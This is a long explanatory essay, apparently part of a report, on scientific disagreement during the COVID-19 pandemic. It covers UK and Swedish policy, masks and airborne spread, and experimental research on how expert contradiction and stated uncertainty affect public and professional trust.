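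The participants disagree about how the call affected Johnson. In *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, Johnson (2023) told the Inquiry that he had been willing to hear the case against lockdown, but that the dissenters "actually seemed to agree with SAGE's position". He wrote that the exercise had given him more confidence in the official advice. But according to GB News' *Covid*, Gupta said that Tegnell had persuaded Johnson to choose looser rules and that every expert except Edmunds agreed about the merits of the Swedish approach. That is hard to reconcile with McLean's role. McLean did not remember Johnson saying anything in response, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

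### The short lockdown that did not happen

SAGE met on Monday 21 September, and *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) lists Edmunds and McLean as present. The group put a "circuit-breaker", a short national lockdown, at the top of its list of measures to consider immediately. It also advised moving nearly all university teaching online and warned against confining measures to small areas, as The Week's *Revealed* reports. The next day Johnson told people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m. In October he introduced local tiers of restrictions.

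The Office for National Statistics estimated that about 104,000 people in England had the virus in mid-September and about 619,000 at the end of October. Infections doubled every 16 days over that 42-day period, so each 16-day delay meant starting a lockdown with twice as many infections. Hallett quotes what Vallance wrote about Johnson in his diary on 22 July 2020: "PM struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

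Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown on 31 October 2020, and it began on 5 November. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that a circuit-breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

The evidence that the call was a turning point is weak, although critics treated it as one. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021) described Gupta, Heneghan and Tegnell as having "yanked the ear" of the prime minister and the chancellor. But Johnson wrote that he already wanted to give the Rule of 6 a chance, and that he had always placed Edmunds at the gloomier end of scientific opinion. He also repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions in September and October, according to the Inquiry's summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). He would have been more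 consistent if the dissenters had converted him.

The split probably did not cause the delay, but it made the delay easier to defend, because Johnson could say he had tested the scientists' advice before rejecting it. His own account makes the decision harder to excuse. If the call did strengthen his confidence in the official advice, as he said, he turned that advice down two days later while believing it.

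### What ministers made of a single view

SAGE combined its members' views because a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended giving ministers one rounded statement. Its members were not always as unanimous as they appeared. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, told the Inquiry that officials and ministers did not always hear minority views, and that a single view would steer them down one route. The minutes graded confidence as high or low only occasionally, and Whitty said they should have graded it from the beginning. He added that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, but anyone who read only the minutes would have missed it.

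Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the system. He thought that if Johnson heard a range of opinions, he would ask which one to listen to and then rely on one person's view. Johnson's handling of the 20 September call only partly fits this prediction. He did not pick one scientist, but he came away with an impression of agreement, which the dissenters' email contradicted the next day.

Hallett concluded that the consensus approach had worked on balance, and recommended that future minutes state levels of confidence and explain the causes of uncertainty. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, told her that elected politicians should be able to see the minutes and understand the reasons for dissenting views. Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had ever asked for the papers.

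Advice that scientists had qualified could also sound certain by the time it reached the public. The modellers produced scenarios, which explore what would happen under stated assumptions, and ministers often took them for forecasts. When Johnson announced the second lockdown, Vallance showed a chart in which one scenario reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Heneghan correctly pointed out that the same scenario implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the true figure was around 200. His criticism spread quickly because the government had used an outdated scenario to justify a decision. The press then blamed the modellers for failed predictions, although they had not offered the scenarios as predictions.

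Heneghan's access did not stop the lockdown either. He was still talking to Johnson and his advisers on 1 November, the day after it was announced.

### Great Barrington and John Snow

On 4 October 2020, Gupta, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed the Great Barrington Declaration at a free-market think tank in Massachusetts. They called for "focused protection", in which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society protected those at high risk. Ten days later, 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, calling the idea "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Thousands of scientists signed each document, so journalists could present two opposing petitions of experts.

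The Great Barrington Declaration was right that the risk of dying from COVID-19 depended enormously on age, and that long school closures would do lasting harm. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated later that year that the virus killed about 0.002% of infected 10-year-olds and 15% of infected 85-year-olds. But the declaration did not explain in any detail how to keep the virus away from older people who lived with younger relatives or depended on carers. It also warned against keeping restrictions until a vaccine was available, and Pfizer announced a successful vaccine trial on 9 November, five weeks after the declaration was signed. Any deaths caused by pursuing herd immunity through infection that winter would have come just before vaccines offered a much safer way to reach it.

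The memorandum was right that vaccines would arrive within months, but it overstated the case against natural immunity by saying there was no evidence that infection gave lasting protection. By January 2021, a large study of British health workers had found that a past infection cut the risk of another by 83% for at least five months.

Neither document seems to have changed British policy. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the House of Commons on 13 October that the declaration's central claims were "emphatically false", but the government did not order the national lockdown its own advisers had asked for. In Washington, Bhattacharya, Gupta and Kulldorff met the US health secretary the day after they signed the declaration. A senior official then told reporters that the White House was not endorsing the declaration, which instead endorsed what President Trump had been doing for months.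 This suggests the White House used the scientists to justify a policy it already had.

### Masks

In early 2020, health authorities in Europe and the United States told healthy people not to wear masks. Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, wrote in a post on 29 February that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public but that health workers needed them. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in March that people would notice the contradiction. Officials could have explained that the real problem was a shortage.

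Few good trials had tested masks in the community at the time, so advisers could honestly have said that nobody knew how well they worked. Officials instead went from having no proof that masks worked to saying that they did not, the same error that officials in L'Aquila made about the earthquake. George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, contradicted them on 27 March, saying that people in Europe and America were making a "big mistake" by not wearing masks.

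The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice on masks on 3 April, the WHO did so on 5 June, and England made masks compulsory in shops on 24 July. The CDC cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which was a sound reason to change. Critics may have sped up the reversals, but supply may also have played a part, since governments that had run out of masks in March had more by summer.

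Later evidence supported neither side's certainty. In a trial covering 600 Bangladeshi villages, promoting masks raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. A 2023 Cochrane review of trials reported that masks made little or no difference in the community, but Cochrane's editor-in-chief then explained that the results were inconclusive and did not show that masks fail. Masks probably help somewhat, depending heavily on the type of mask and how consistently people wear it, but few advisers were that cautious in 2020.

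### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said that the virus travelled mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, so people should keep their distance and wash their hands. By convention, the WHO counted any particle wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as a droplet.

That convention conflicts with basic physics. A small sphere of diameter *d* falls through still air at a speed of

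*v* = *ρgd*² / 18*μ*

where *ρ* is its density, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the viscosity of air. A water droplet 5 micrometres wide falls at about 0.76 millimetres per second and takes more than half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Only much larger ones drop quickly: at 100 micrometres, the same fall takes about five seconds. Many of the particles that the WHO called heavy droplets could therefore drift across a room.

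Evidence from outbreaks soon supported the same conclusion. After a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March, 53 of the 61 people present fell ill, and two died. The singers had avoided handshakes and hugs, and many had not been close to the person who probably brought the virus.

Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Brisbane, and several dozen colleagues privately raised their concerns about airborne spread with the WHO in early April, without success. On 6 July she and Donald Milton published an open appeal with the support of 239 scientists. A WHO official acknowledged the emerging evidence the next day, and within the week the organisation accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It did not clearly state until 2021 that people could catch the virus by inhaling it at a distance. In 2022 Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist,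 said the WHO should have done this far earlier.

The dissenters were right on the main point, and within days of going public they achieved what they had not in three months of private argument. The WHO had no preferred policy that the disagreement could help advance, although accepting the dissenters' view would have meant admitting that hospitals needed better masks and buildings needed better ventilation. Researchers still disagree about how much infection happens beyond close range.

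National governments took longer to act. Britain adopted the slogan "Hands, Face, Space" in September 2020, two months after the open appeal, and added "Fresh Air" only in March 2021, as the campaign posters in Hallett's report show. An authority's early categorical statement can keep shaping practice long after the authority has withdrawn it.

### Sweden

Sweden's constitution bars ministers from directing agencies' decisions in individual cases, and the government traditionally follows agencies' expert advice. The Public Health Agency therefore largely ran the early response, with Tegnell as its public face. The response relied mostly on voluntary distancing, and primary schools, shops and restaurants stayed open. On 14 April 2020, 22 researchers wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the agency had failed and that politicians must step in. Tegnell disputed their figures, and the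 government continued to back him.

The agency made its own mistakes in public. On 21 April it published an estimate of 999 undetected infections for every confirmed case in Stockholm. With some 6,000 confirmed cases, this implied six million infections in a region of 2.4 million people, and the agency withdrew the report within hours. Tegnell was also saying that Stockholm might reach herd immunity within weeks, but in May the agency reported that only 7.3% of Stockholmers tested in late April had antibodies. By then a sceptic could reasonably have doubted the agency's competence, and its critics gained standing.

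By February 2021, Sweden had lost far more people to COVID-19 than its neighbours. The death counts below come from a Byline Times report that month, and the rates are those counts divided by population.

| Country | Deaths from COVID-19 | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 12,000 | 1,150 |
| Denmark | 2,200 | 380 |
| Finland | 700 | 130 |
| Norway | 600 | 110 |

The gap later narrowed, and over 2020 to 2022 Sweden's excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from past years) was among the lowest in Europe. Earlier measures could have saved lives in the first year, as the critics said, but predictions of a catastrophe far worse than in countries with lockdowns were wrong.

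A national commission led by the former judge Mats Melin gave a similarly divided verdict in February 2022. It found that relying on advice and voluntary action was basically right, but that Sweden should have acted earlier and more forcefully in February and March 2020, for example by asking people returning from winter holidays abroad to stay at home for a week. It also found that the government had depended too one-sidedly on the agency and should have taken charge itself. In an earlier report on care homes, the commission concluded that Sweden had failed to protect older people, and that the biggest cause was the spread of the virus in society at large. This is strong evidence against focused protection, because a rich country with good registers tried to shield its oldest residents and failed.

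The researchers' protest had no visible effect on policy in the spring. The government became more assertive in November, when it limited public gatherings to eight people, and a temporary pandemic law took effect in January 2021. These steps followed a second wave that was more severe than Tegnell had expected, so ministers were responding more to the deaths than to the critics. Swedish ministers did not need an outside scientist who agreed with them, because they could defer to the agency.

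### From dissent to office

In *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta*, submitted to the Inquiry, Gupta (2023) still criticised national lockdowns. Hallett rejected her conclusion but agreed that official advice had come from too narrow a circle. Vallance had admitted that SAGE tended to choose people its organisers already knew. Hallett recommended a register of experts that the government would refresh through open calls for applications. The UK government (2026) responded to her report on 25 March 2026.

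In the United States, two of the dissenters, Bhattacharya and Kulldorff, later gained government posts. In October 2020, four days after the Great Barrington Declaration, Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed colleagues about its "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down". The email became public in 2021. It gave Bhattacharya evidence that officials had wanted to discredit him as well as answer him, though it did not show that the declaration was right. Trump chose him to lead the NIH in November 2024, and the Senate confirmed him by 53 votes to 47 in March 2025. Three months later Kulldorff became chair of the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

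Republicans admired Bhattacharya for having opposed lockdowns, and the official attempt to dismiss him had made him a symbol of dissent. His record as a forecaster does not explain the promotion. In April 2020 he and colleagues tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and found 50 positives. They concluded that the virus was far more common, and therefore far less deadly, than people thought. But they estimated their test's false positive rate at 0.5%, with a margin of error that ran up to 1.7%. At 1.7%, the test would have produced about 57 false positives, more than the 50 positives they found.

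As NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya promised to protect scientists who disagreed with their superiors. In June 2025 hundreds of NIH employees took him at his word and signed the Bethesda Declaration, a protest against cuts to research grants. They modelled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, which he had co-written in 2020. He replied that the protest contained fundamental misconceptions about the agency's policies, but that respectful dissent in science was productive.

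## Does disagreement among experts lower public trust?

Rebekah Nagler and colleagues (2020) surveyed a national sample of Americans that April for *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19*. About three in four said they had recently heard conflicting information from health experts, politicians or both. The share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. It fell by about 24 points among Republicans but only about 5 among Democrats. Both groups had lived through the same scientific disputes, so the disputes alone cannot explain the fall.

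Surveys also cannot show whether distrust or awareness of disagreement came first, because people who already distrust scientists may be quicker to notice them disagreeing. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a disagreement. They can also separate the effects of experts contradicting one another, admitting uncertainty, and changing their advice, which happened together in the pandemic.

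### Experts who contradict one another

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) is the broadest survey of this research. It covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared people who read a scientific message that mentioned some uncertainty with people who read a version that did not. Most of the harmful effects came from messages in which experts or studies contradicted one another. Contradiction never increased people's belief in the message, trust in its source or willingness to follow it. The reviewers counted no harmful effects from ranges and probabilities, although in one early study these made the source seem more honest but less expert.

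Gustafson and Rice list 17 articles in which contradiction had a negative effect, but only four reported that it lowered the credibility of the research or its source. In ten, it made people think that scientists were less certain, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw from hearing them disagree. Many of the samples were also small, and counting results gives an experiment on 100 students as much weight as one on 2,000 adults.

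Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled 43 articles to measure these effects in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Contradiction made people's attitudes slightly more negative (*d* = −0.12) and had no detectable effect on credibility. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.12 means that the average person who read a contradiction falls at the 45th percentile of those who didn't. Ranges and probabilities had a similar effect on attitudes (−0.15), so the evidence that contradiction does more harm than other kinds of uncertainty is weaker than it seemed in 2020.

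These averages hide opposite reactions. In two experiments by Aklin and Urpelainen, described by Gustafson and Rice, participants read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. The effect of disagreement also varies by subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested a national sample of 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* and found that contradiction did some harm on climate change but none on the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

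Quoting one expert on each side can make a small minority look larger than it is. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort the public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many members of a panel of economists took each side of a question. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which the panel largely agreed from those on which it was divided, even though they had the full count. Journalists who presented the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum as rival petitions likewise gave readers two opposing views, but no count of the experts on each side.

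Readers pay some attention to who is dissenting. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 105 students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australians. Participants read 16 short invented news articles, in each of which a scientist reported a finding and another professor called it debatable. The critic worked in either the same field or a different one, and half of the critics had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Participants then rated the first scientist from 0 to 10.

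| Sample | Trust after criticism from a specialist | Trust after criticism from an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.83 | 6.54 |
| International online sample | 6.03 | 6.55 |
| Australian online sample | 6.55 | 7.05 |

A critic from the relevant field lowered trust in the scientist by about half a point more than a critic from another field. The critic's vested interests had a much smaller effect. The Australians trusted critics with vested interests less, but this did not make them trust the criticized scientist more. Even in the student sample, trust in the scientist was only about a quarter of a point higher when the critic had a vested interest. Every article included a critic, so the experiments cannot show how much participants would have trusted the scientist without any dissent.

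People also differ in why they think experts disagree. In surveys that van Antwerpen and colleagues summarise, people with less education and lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to blame incompetence. Those with more education and higher scores were more likely to say that the question was complex, that chance played a part or that the experts were biased. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject mostly blamed bias. The explanation matters because experts are discredited by incompetence or bias but not by the difficulty of a question. Experts can influence which explanation people choose by saying what they disagree about.

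The psychologist Michael Smithson identified another reason people dislike contradiction between experts, which he called conflict aversion. People prefer two experts who agree that a risk is between 20% and 60% to one who says 20% and another who says 60%, even though both pairs give them about the same amount of information. They also tend to think worse of the experts who contradict each other, although each of those experts gave a more precise estimate.

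### Experts who admit that they are unsure

Advisers often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of this fear. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows how much each addition changed trust across the four experiments combined, as the effect size *d*.

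| How the text expressed the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| In words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving the uncertainty as a range made people trust the number slightly less, which is sensible if they had assumed it was exact, and hardly affected their trust in its source. Describing the uncertainty only in words reduced trust more, probably because readers learned that the number was uncertain but not by how much. Even so, when the four experiments were analyzed separately, the vague wording significantly lowered trust in the source in only one.

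The researchers then persuaded BBC News to show its readers different versions of a real article in October 2019. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered the survey noticed the added uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less. During the pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the online test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). As in the earlier online test, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

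These measurements came from official statisticians and did not lead to evacuations. Gustafson and Rice report a study closer to the problem in L'Aquila, in which Nakayachi and colleagues tested 750 adults. Participants trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limits. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. They found scientists more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists themselves mentioned the limitations of their study.

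Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 experiments and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust. In 23 of them, it made no significant difference. The result was the same for the seven best-designed studies. In some of the others, the comparison group had also read a message containing uncertainty, which would hide an effect.

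An average effect of zero can still mean that some people trust the source more and others less. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one study of COVID-19 vaccines with about 600 Americans and another of extreme weather with 1,001. In the vaccine study, some participants read that the vaccines had no link with Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, and others read that they did. Admitting uncertainty made people trust a statement less if it matched their beliefs and more if it contradicted them. A volcanologist who says "probably safe, but we cannot be sure" may therefore reassure residents who are afraid to return while annoying those who are keen to go home.

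### Experts who change their advice

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on pandemic forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 models could raise support for using them, but if the projections later changed, the gain could shrink or trust in science could fall. According to Lab News' *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*, alarming accounts of the projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Advisers who sound certain can therefore gain influence quickly but lose credibility if their projections change.

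The experiments also showed that criticism of the models by Democratic politicians did more damage than the same criticism by Republicans. This is probably because Americans in 2020 expected Democrats to defend the models and Republicans to attack them.

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested whether advisers can protect their credibility by warning that their advice will change (*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*). They first showed 300 Canadians and Americans short summaries of pandemic guidance that stressed either what had stayed the same or what had changed, such as officials first advising against masks and then recommending them. People who read about the changes thought scientists less expert and less trustworthy than the others did.

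In a larger study of 1,399 Americans, half first read a 98-word explanation that scientific knowledge improves over time, so officials who follow the best evidence will have to revise their advice. Participants rated public health authorities from 1 to 7.

| | Guidance stayed the same | Guidance changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expertise, no explanation** | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| **Expertise, with explanation** | 5.01 | 5.09 |
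| **Trustworthiness, no explanation** | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| **Trustworthiness, with explanation** | 4.98 | 5.08 |

The explanation closed the gap partly by raising the ratings of authorities who had changed their advice and partly by lowering the ratings of those who had not. For expertise, the loss was larger than the gain. The explanation therefore seems useful when a revision is likely and slightly harmful when it is not. There was no neutral version of the guidance, so the original gap could have arisen because changing advice lowered ratings or because consistent advice raised them. The explanation also came from researchers, and it may sound like an excuse if officials give it themselves while reversing their advice.

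Advisers can also prepare for a reversal by admitting their doubts at the start. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 800 people to read an invented announcement that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. New evidence then contradicted it. Participants lost less trust in the authority if it had said that its conclusion was uncertain. The World Health Organization expressed no such uncertainty in its early claim about airborne spread.

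### Confident advisers

Even if admitting doubt does little harm, confident advisers are still very persuasive. The weight-guessing and witness experiments suggest that this is because confidence damages an adviser's credibility only once people learn that the adviser was wrong.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, later showed that some overconfident advisers keep their credibility even after they are shown to be wrong. Participants judged potential advisers and collaborators who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner, and then learned how well these people had performed. Those who had claimed too much in words ended up with worse reputations than cautious people. Those who had only looked and sounded sure of themselves kept their advantage, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that turned out to be false. A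 volcanologist who says "it will not erupt" therefore puts their reputation at greater risk than one who only looks relaxed on television, although both may persuade people to stay at home.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished advisers' confidence in themselves from their certainty about the outcome. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice before forecasting uncertain events. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

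This helps explain why a vague warning did more harm than a range in the unemployment experiments. Listeners who hear "we don't really know" conclude that the adviser has little to offer, whereas "we put the chance at 30%, and here is why" shows them that the adviser has done the work. An adviser can therefore state how uncertain a claim is and still sound confident.

### False alarms

Advisers who warn of disasters fear that people will ignore them after a few false alarms. Any one volcano has had too few warnings to test this, but the United States has had thousands of tornado warnings, about three-quarters of them false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, after the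 researchers allowed for other differences between the storms and places.

People's own accounts do not fit this well. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their impressions did not match the false alarm rates in their counties. Those rates also did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that earlier false alarms did not significantly affect whether coastal residents of the Carolinas left home for two hurricanes in 1996. People may not do what they say they would, and the death rates may reflect differences between places that the researchers could not measure. On this evidence, false alarms probably reduce people's response somewhat, but much less than advisers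 fear.

Better warnings could reduce the damage further. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants used the advice they were given less sensibly when it produced a great many false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms did not help. Adding the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Probabilities could therefore also help seismologists during earthquake swarms, when most justified warnings turn out to be false alarms.

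Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, but an evacuation can last months, as it did in Guadeloupe, where many evacuees later said they would leave again only if forced. Studies of weather warnings may therefore understate how much a long evacuation lowers trust in the people who ordered it.

### From invented cases to real crises

Most participants in the experiments on trust were online volunteers who read one short text about an invented or distant case. Dries, Schneider and colleagues point out that most of the studies they reviewed had no real communicator. The contradictions were also mild, such as a professor calling a finding "debatable", whereas Tazieff told a television audience that his diagnosis was the only valid one. Few researchers have tested what happens when two advisers make opposite categorical claims about whether the audience is in danger, the kind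 of case in which the earlier worked example predicts a large loss of trust. The small effects on credibility are therefore good evidence that ordinary scientific disagreement does little harm, but weaker evidence about a public split in an emergency.

With that limit, the results suggest that people mostly learn from disagreement that a question is open, that stating probabilities reduces advisers' credibility very little, and that advisers lose more credibility when a confident claim fails. Some of that loss is deserved, as when residents of L'Aquila stopped believing official reassurances after the earthquake. Charlotte Dries, in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), made a point borrowed from the philosopher Onora O'Neill that trust is valuable only when it goes to people who are worthy of it, so scientists should try to be more trustworthy rather than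 more trusted.

Politics can affect people's views more than whether the speaker is an expert. In May 2020, Case, Eddy and colleagues showed 4,686 Americans arguments about pandemic measures, some from experts such as a physician and others from ordinary people such as a recovering patient (*The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19*, 2021). Whether the speaker was an expert made no difference to people's views, but their ideology, the news they watched and their age did. The researchers could compare the two kinds of speaker in only two of the four cases, because in the others they had mistakenly left the title "Dr." on the ordinary speakers.

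People do, however, care whether scientists themselves seem political. Seyd, Hamm and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States in February 2022 for *'Follow the Science'*. Half saw pairs of invented government scientists and chose the one they would trust more for information about COVID-19. They chose scientists whose work was high-quality 62% of the time and those whose work was poor 34%. Independence from politicians mattered nearly as much. Participants chose scientists who followed only the evidence 61% of the time and those who adjusted their decisions to suit politicians' beliefs 40%. They also chose scientists who always admitted when the evidence contradicted earlier claims 12 percentage points more often than those who rarely did.

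The same survey asked about real scientists. People who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions of infections had often been wrong trusted them 1.9 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who strongly disagreed. Distrust may have made people more likely to remember the predictions as wrong. People who thought the predictions had been wrong also trusted the government less, so ministers may lose credibility when their advisers' forecasts are wrong.

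## How do officials and other professionals react when their experts conflict?

Officials decide whether to evacuate a town or close its schools, but most participants in the experiments on trust were members of the public. Researchers have rarely studied how officials react when their advisers conflict. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, showing officials two scientists who make opposite categorical claims about a danger. The available evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, insurers who read conflicting estimates, and officials who read mostly undisputed research.

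Studies of the public may be a fair guide to how officials react. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of British opinion on automated nuclear weapons, cites Kertzer's meta-analysis of 162 experimental effects measured in both the public and elites. More than 98% of the effects did not differ in direction between the two groups, and almost 90% did not differ in size. Studies of nuclear issues have found larger gaps, so the similarity may not hold for every high-stakes decision.

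### Conflict aversion

Suppose a prefect can consult one of two pairs of volcanologists. In the first pair, both put the chance of an eruption this month between 10% and 30%. In the second, one says 10% and the other says 30%. If the prefect trusts all four equally and has no reason to favour any part of the range, the best estimate is 20% either way, so the cost-loss rule leads to the same action. Conflict-averse people would still choose the first pair.

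Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found in three studies that people prefer vague sources to conflicting ones. Smithson suggested that conflict makes people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy, and that it forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can agree with two vague ones.

The suspicion is partly reasonable, but the second pair may be more useful, because the prefect can ask each expert what the other has missed.

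Smithson's participants disliked conflict only in some situations. When the possible outcome was bad, they split almost evenly between the two kinds of advice. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred the conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. In every case, they still found the conflicting sources less credible. Officials in an emergency might therefore be willing to listen to advisers who contradict one another, while finding them less credible.

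Conflict aversion also depends on whether people can compare conflicting advice with imprecise advice. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe an experiment that offered people a certain $5 or a gamble on a larger prize. The chance of winning was either a range, such as 25% to 75%, or two conflicting figures, 25% and 75%. In a similar experiment, reported in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people treated the range and the conflicting figures alike when the alternative was a certain sum, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting figures when choosing between the two gambles. An official in a crisis usually gets one set of advice and has to choose between acting and waiting, which is closer to choosing between a gamble and a certain sum. Conflict aversion may therefore affect real decisions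 less than Smithson's results suggest.

Baillon et al. (2012) found that when sources conflict, people give extra weight to those who express certainty. If one adviser says that a volcano will not erupt and another puts the chance at 40%, their average estimate is 20%. An official who gives the certain adviser twice as much weight arrives at about 13%, and might delay an evacuation that the average would justify. Advisers who give probabilities can thus lose influence to a colleague who refuses to, even if that colleague has no better evidence.

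### How insurers price disagreement

Insurers judge risk for a living and often buy estimates from competing firms. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, surveyed 80 employees of American insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost the company $100,000 for every home it damaged, and received estimates of the yearly risk from their two usual modelling firms. The firms either both said 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or strongly disagreed, with one confidently saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant saw all three kinds of estimate, each for a different hazard.

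The table gives the average yearly premium per home for a one-year contract. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

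Insurers charged 25% more for a vague estimate than for a precise one, and 30% more when the firms' estimates conflicted. Cabantous and colleagues took this as evidence that insurers dislike uncertain probabilities. But an insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, and so would also charge 25% more than at 1%. The researchers tried to allow for this in a second analysis, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250, which is 1.25% of $100,000. Their average premiums are therefore weaker evidence of a dislike of uncertainty than they appear.

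The median premiums suggest that conflict made some insurers more cautious. The median was $1,000 when the firms agreed on 1%, $1,500 when they agreed on the range and $1,925 when they conflicted. Half of the insurers who read conflicting estimates therefore charged at least $1,925, close to the $2,000 they would expect to lose if the more pessimistic firm was right.

Even so, the researchers found no reliable difference between conflict and vagueness overall. Conflict raised premiums by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes, but with fewer than 30 answers in each group, either increase could be due to chance. It lowered premiums for fire by 8.3%, which just reached statistical significance. Cabantous's earlier study of French insurers, *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, found more aversion to conflict than to vagueness, so the American result does not settle the question.

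The questions about the modelling firms are more revealing. The next table shows how many insurers thought both firms were competent.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Flood | 88% | 85% | 76% |
| Hurricane | 66% | 80% | 69% |

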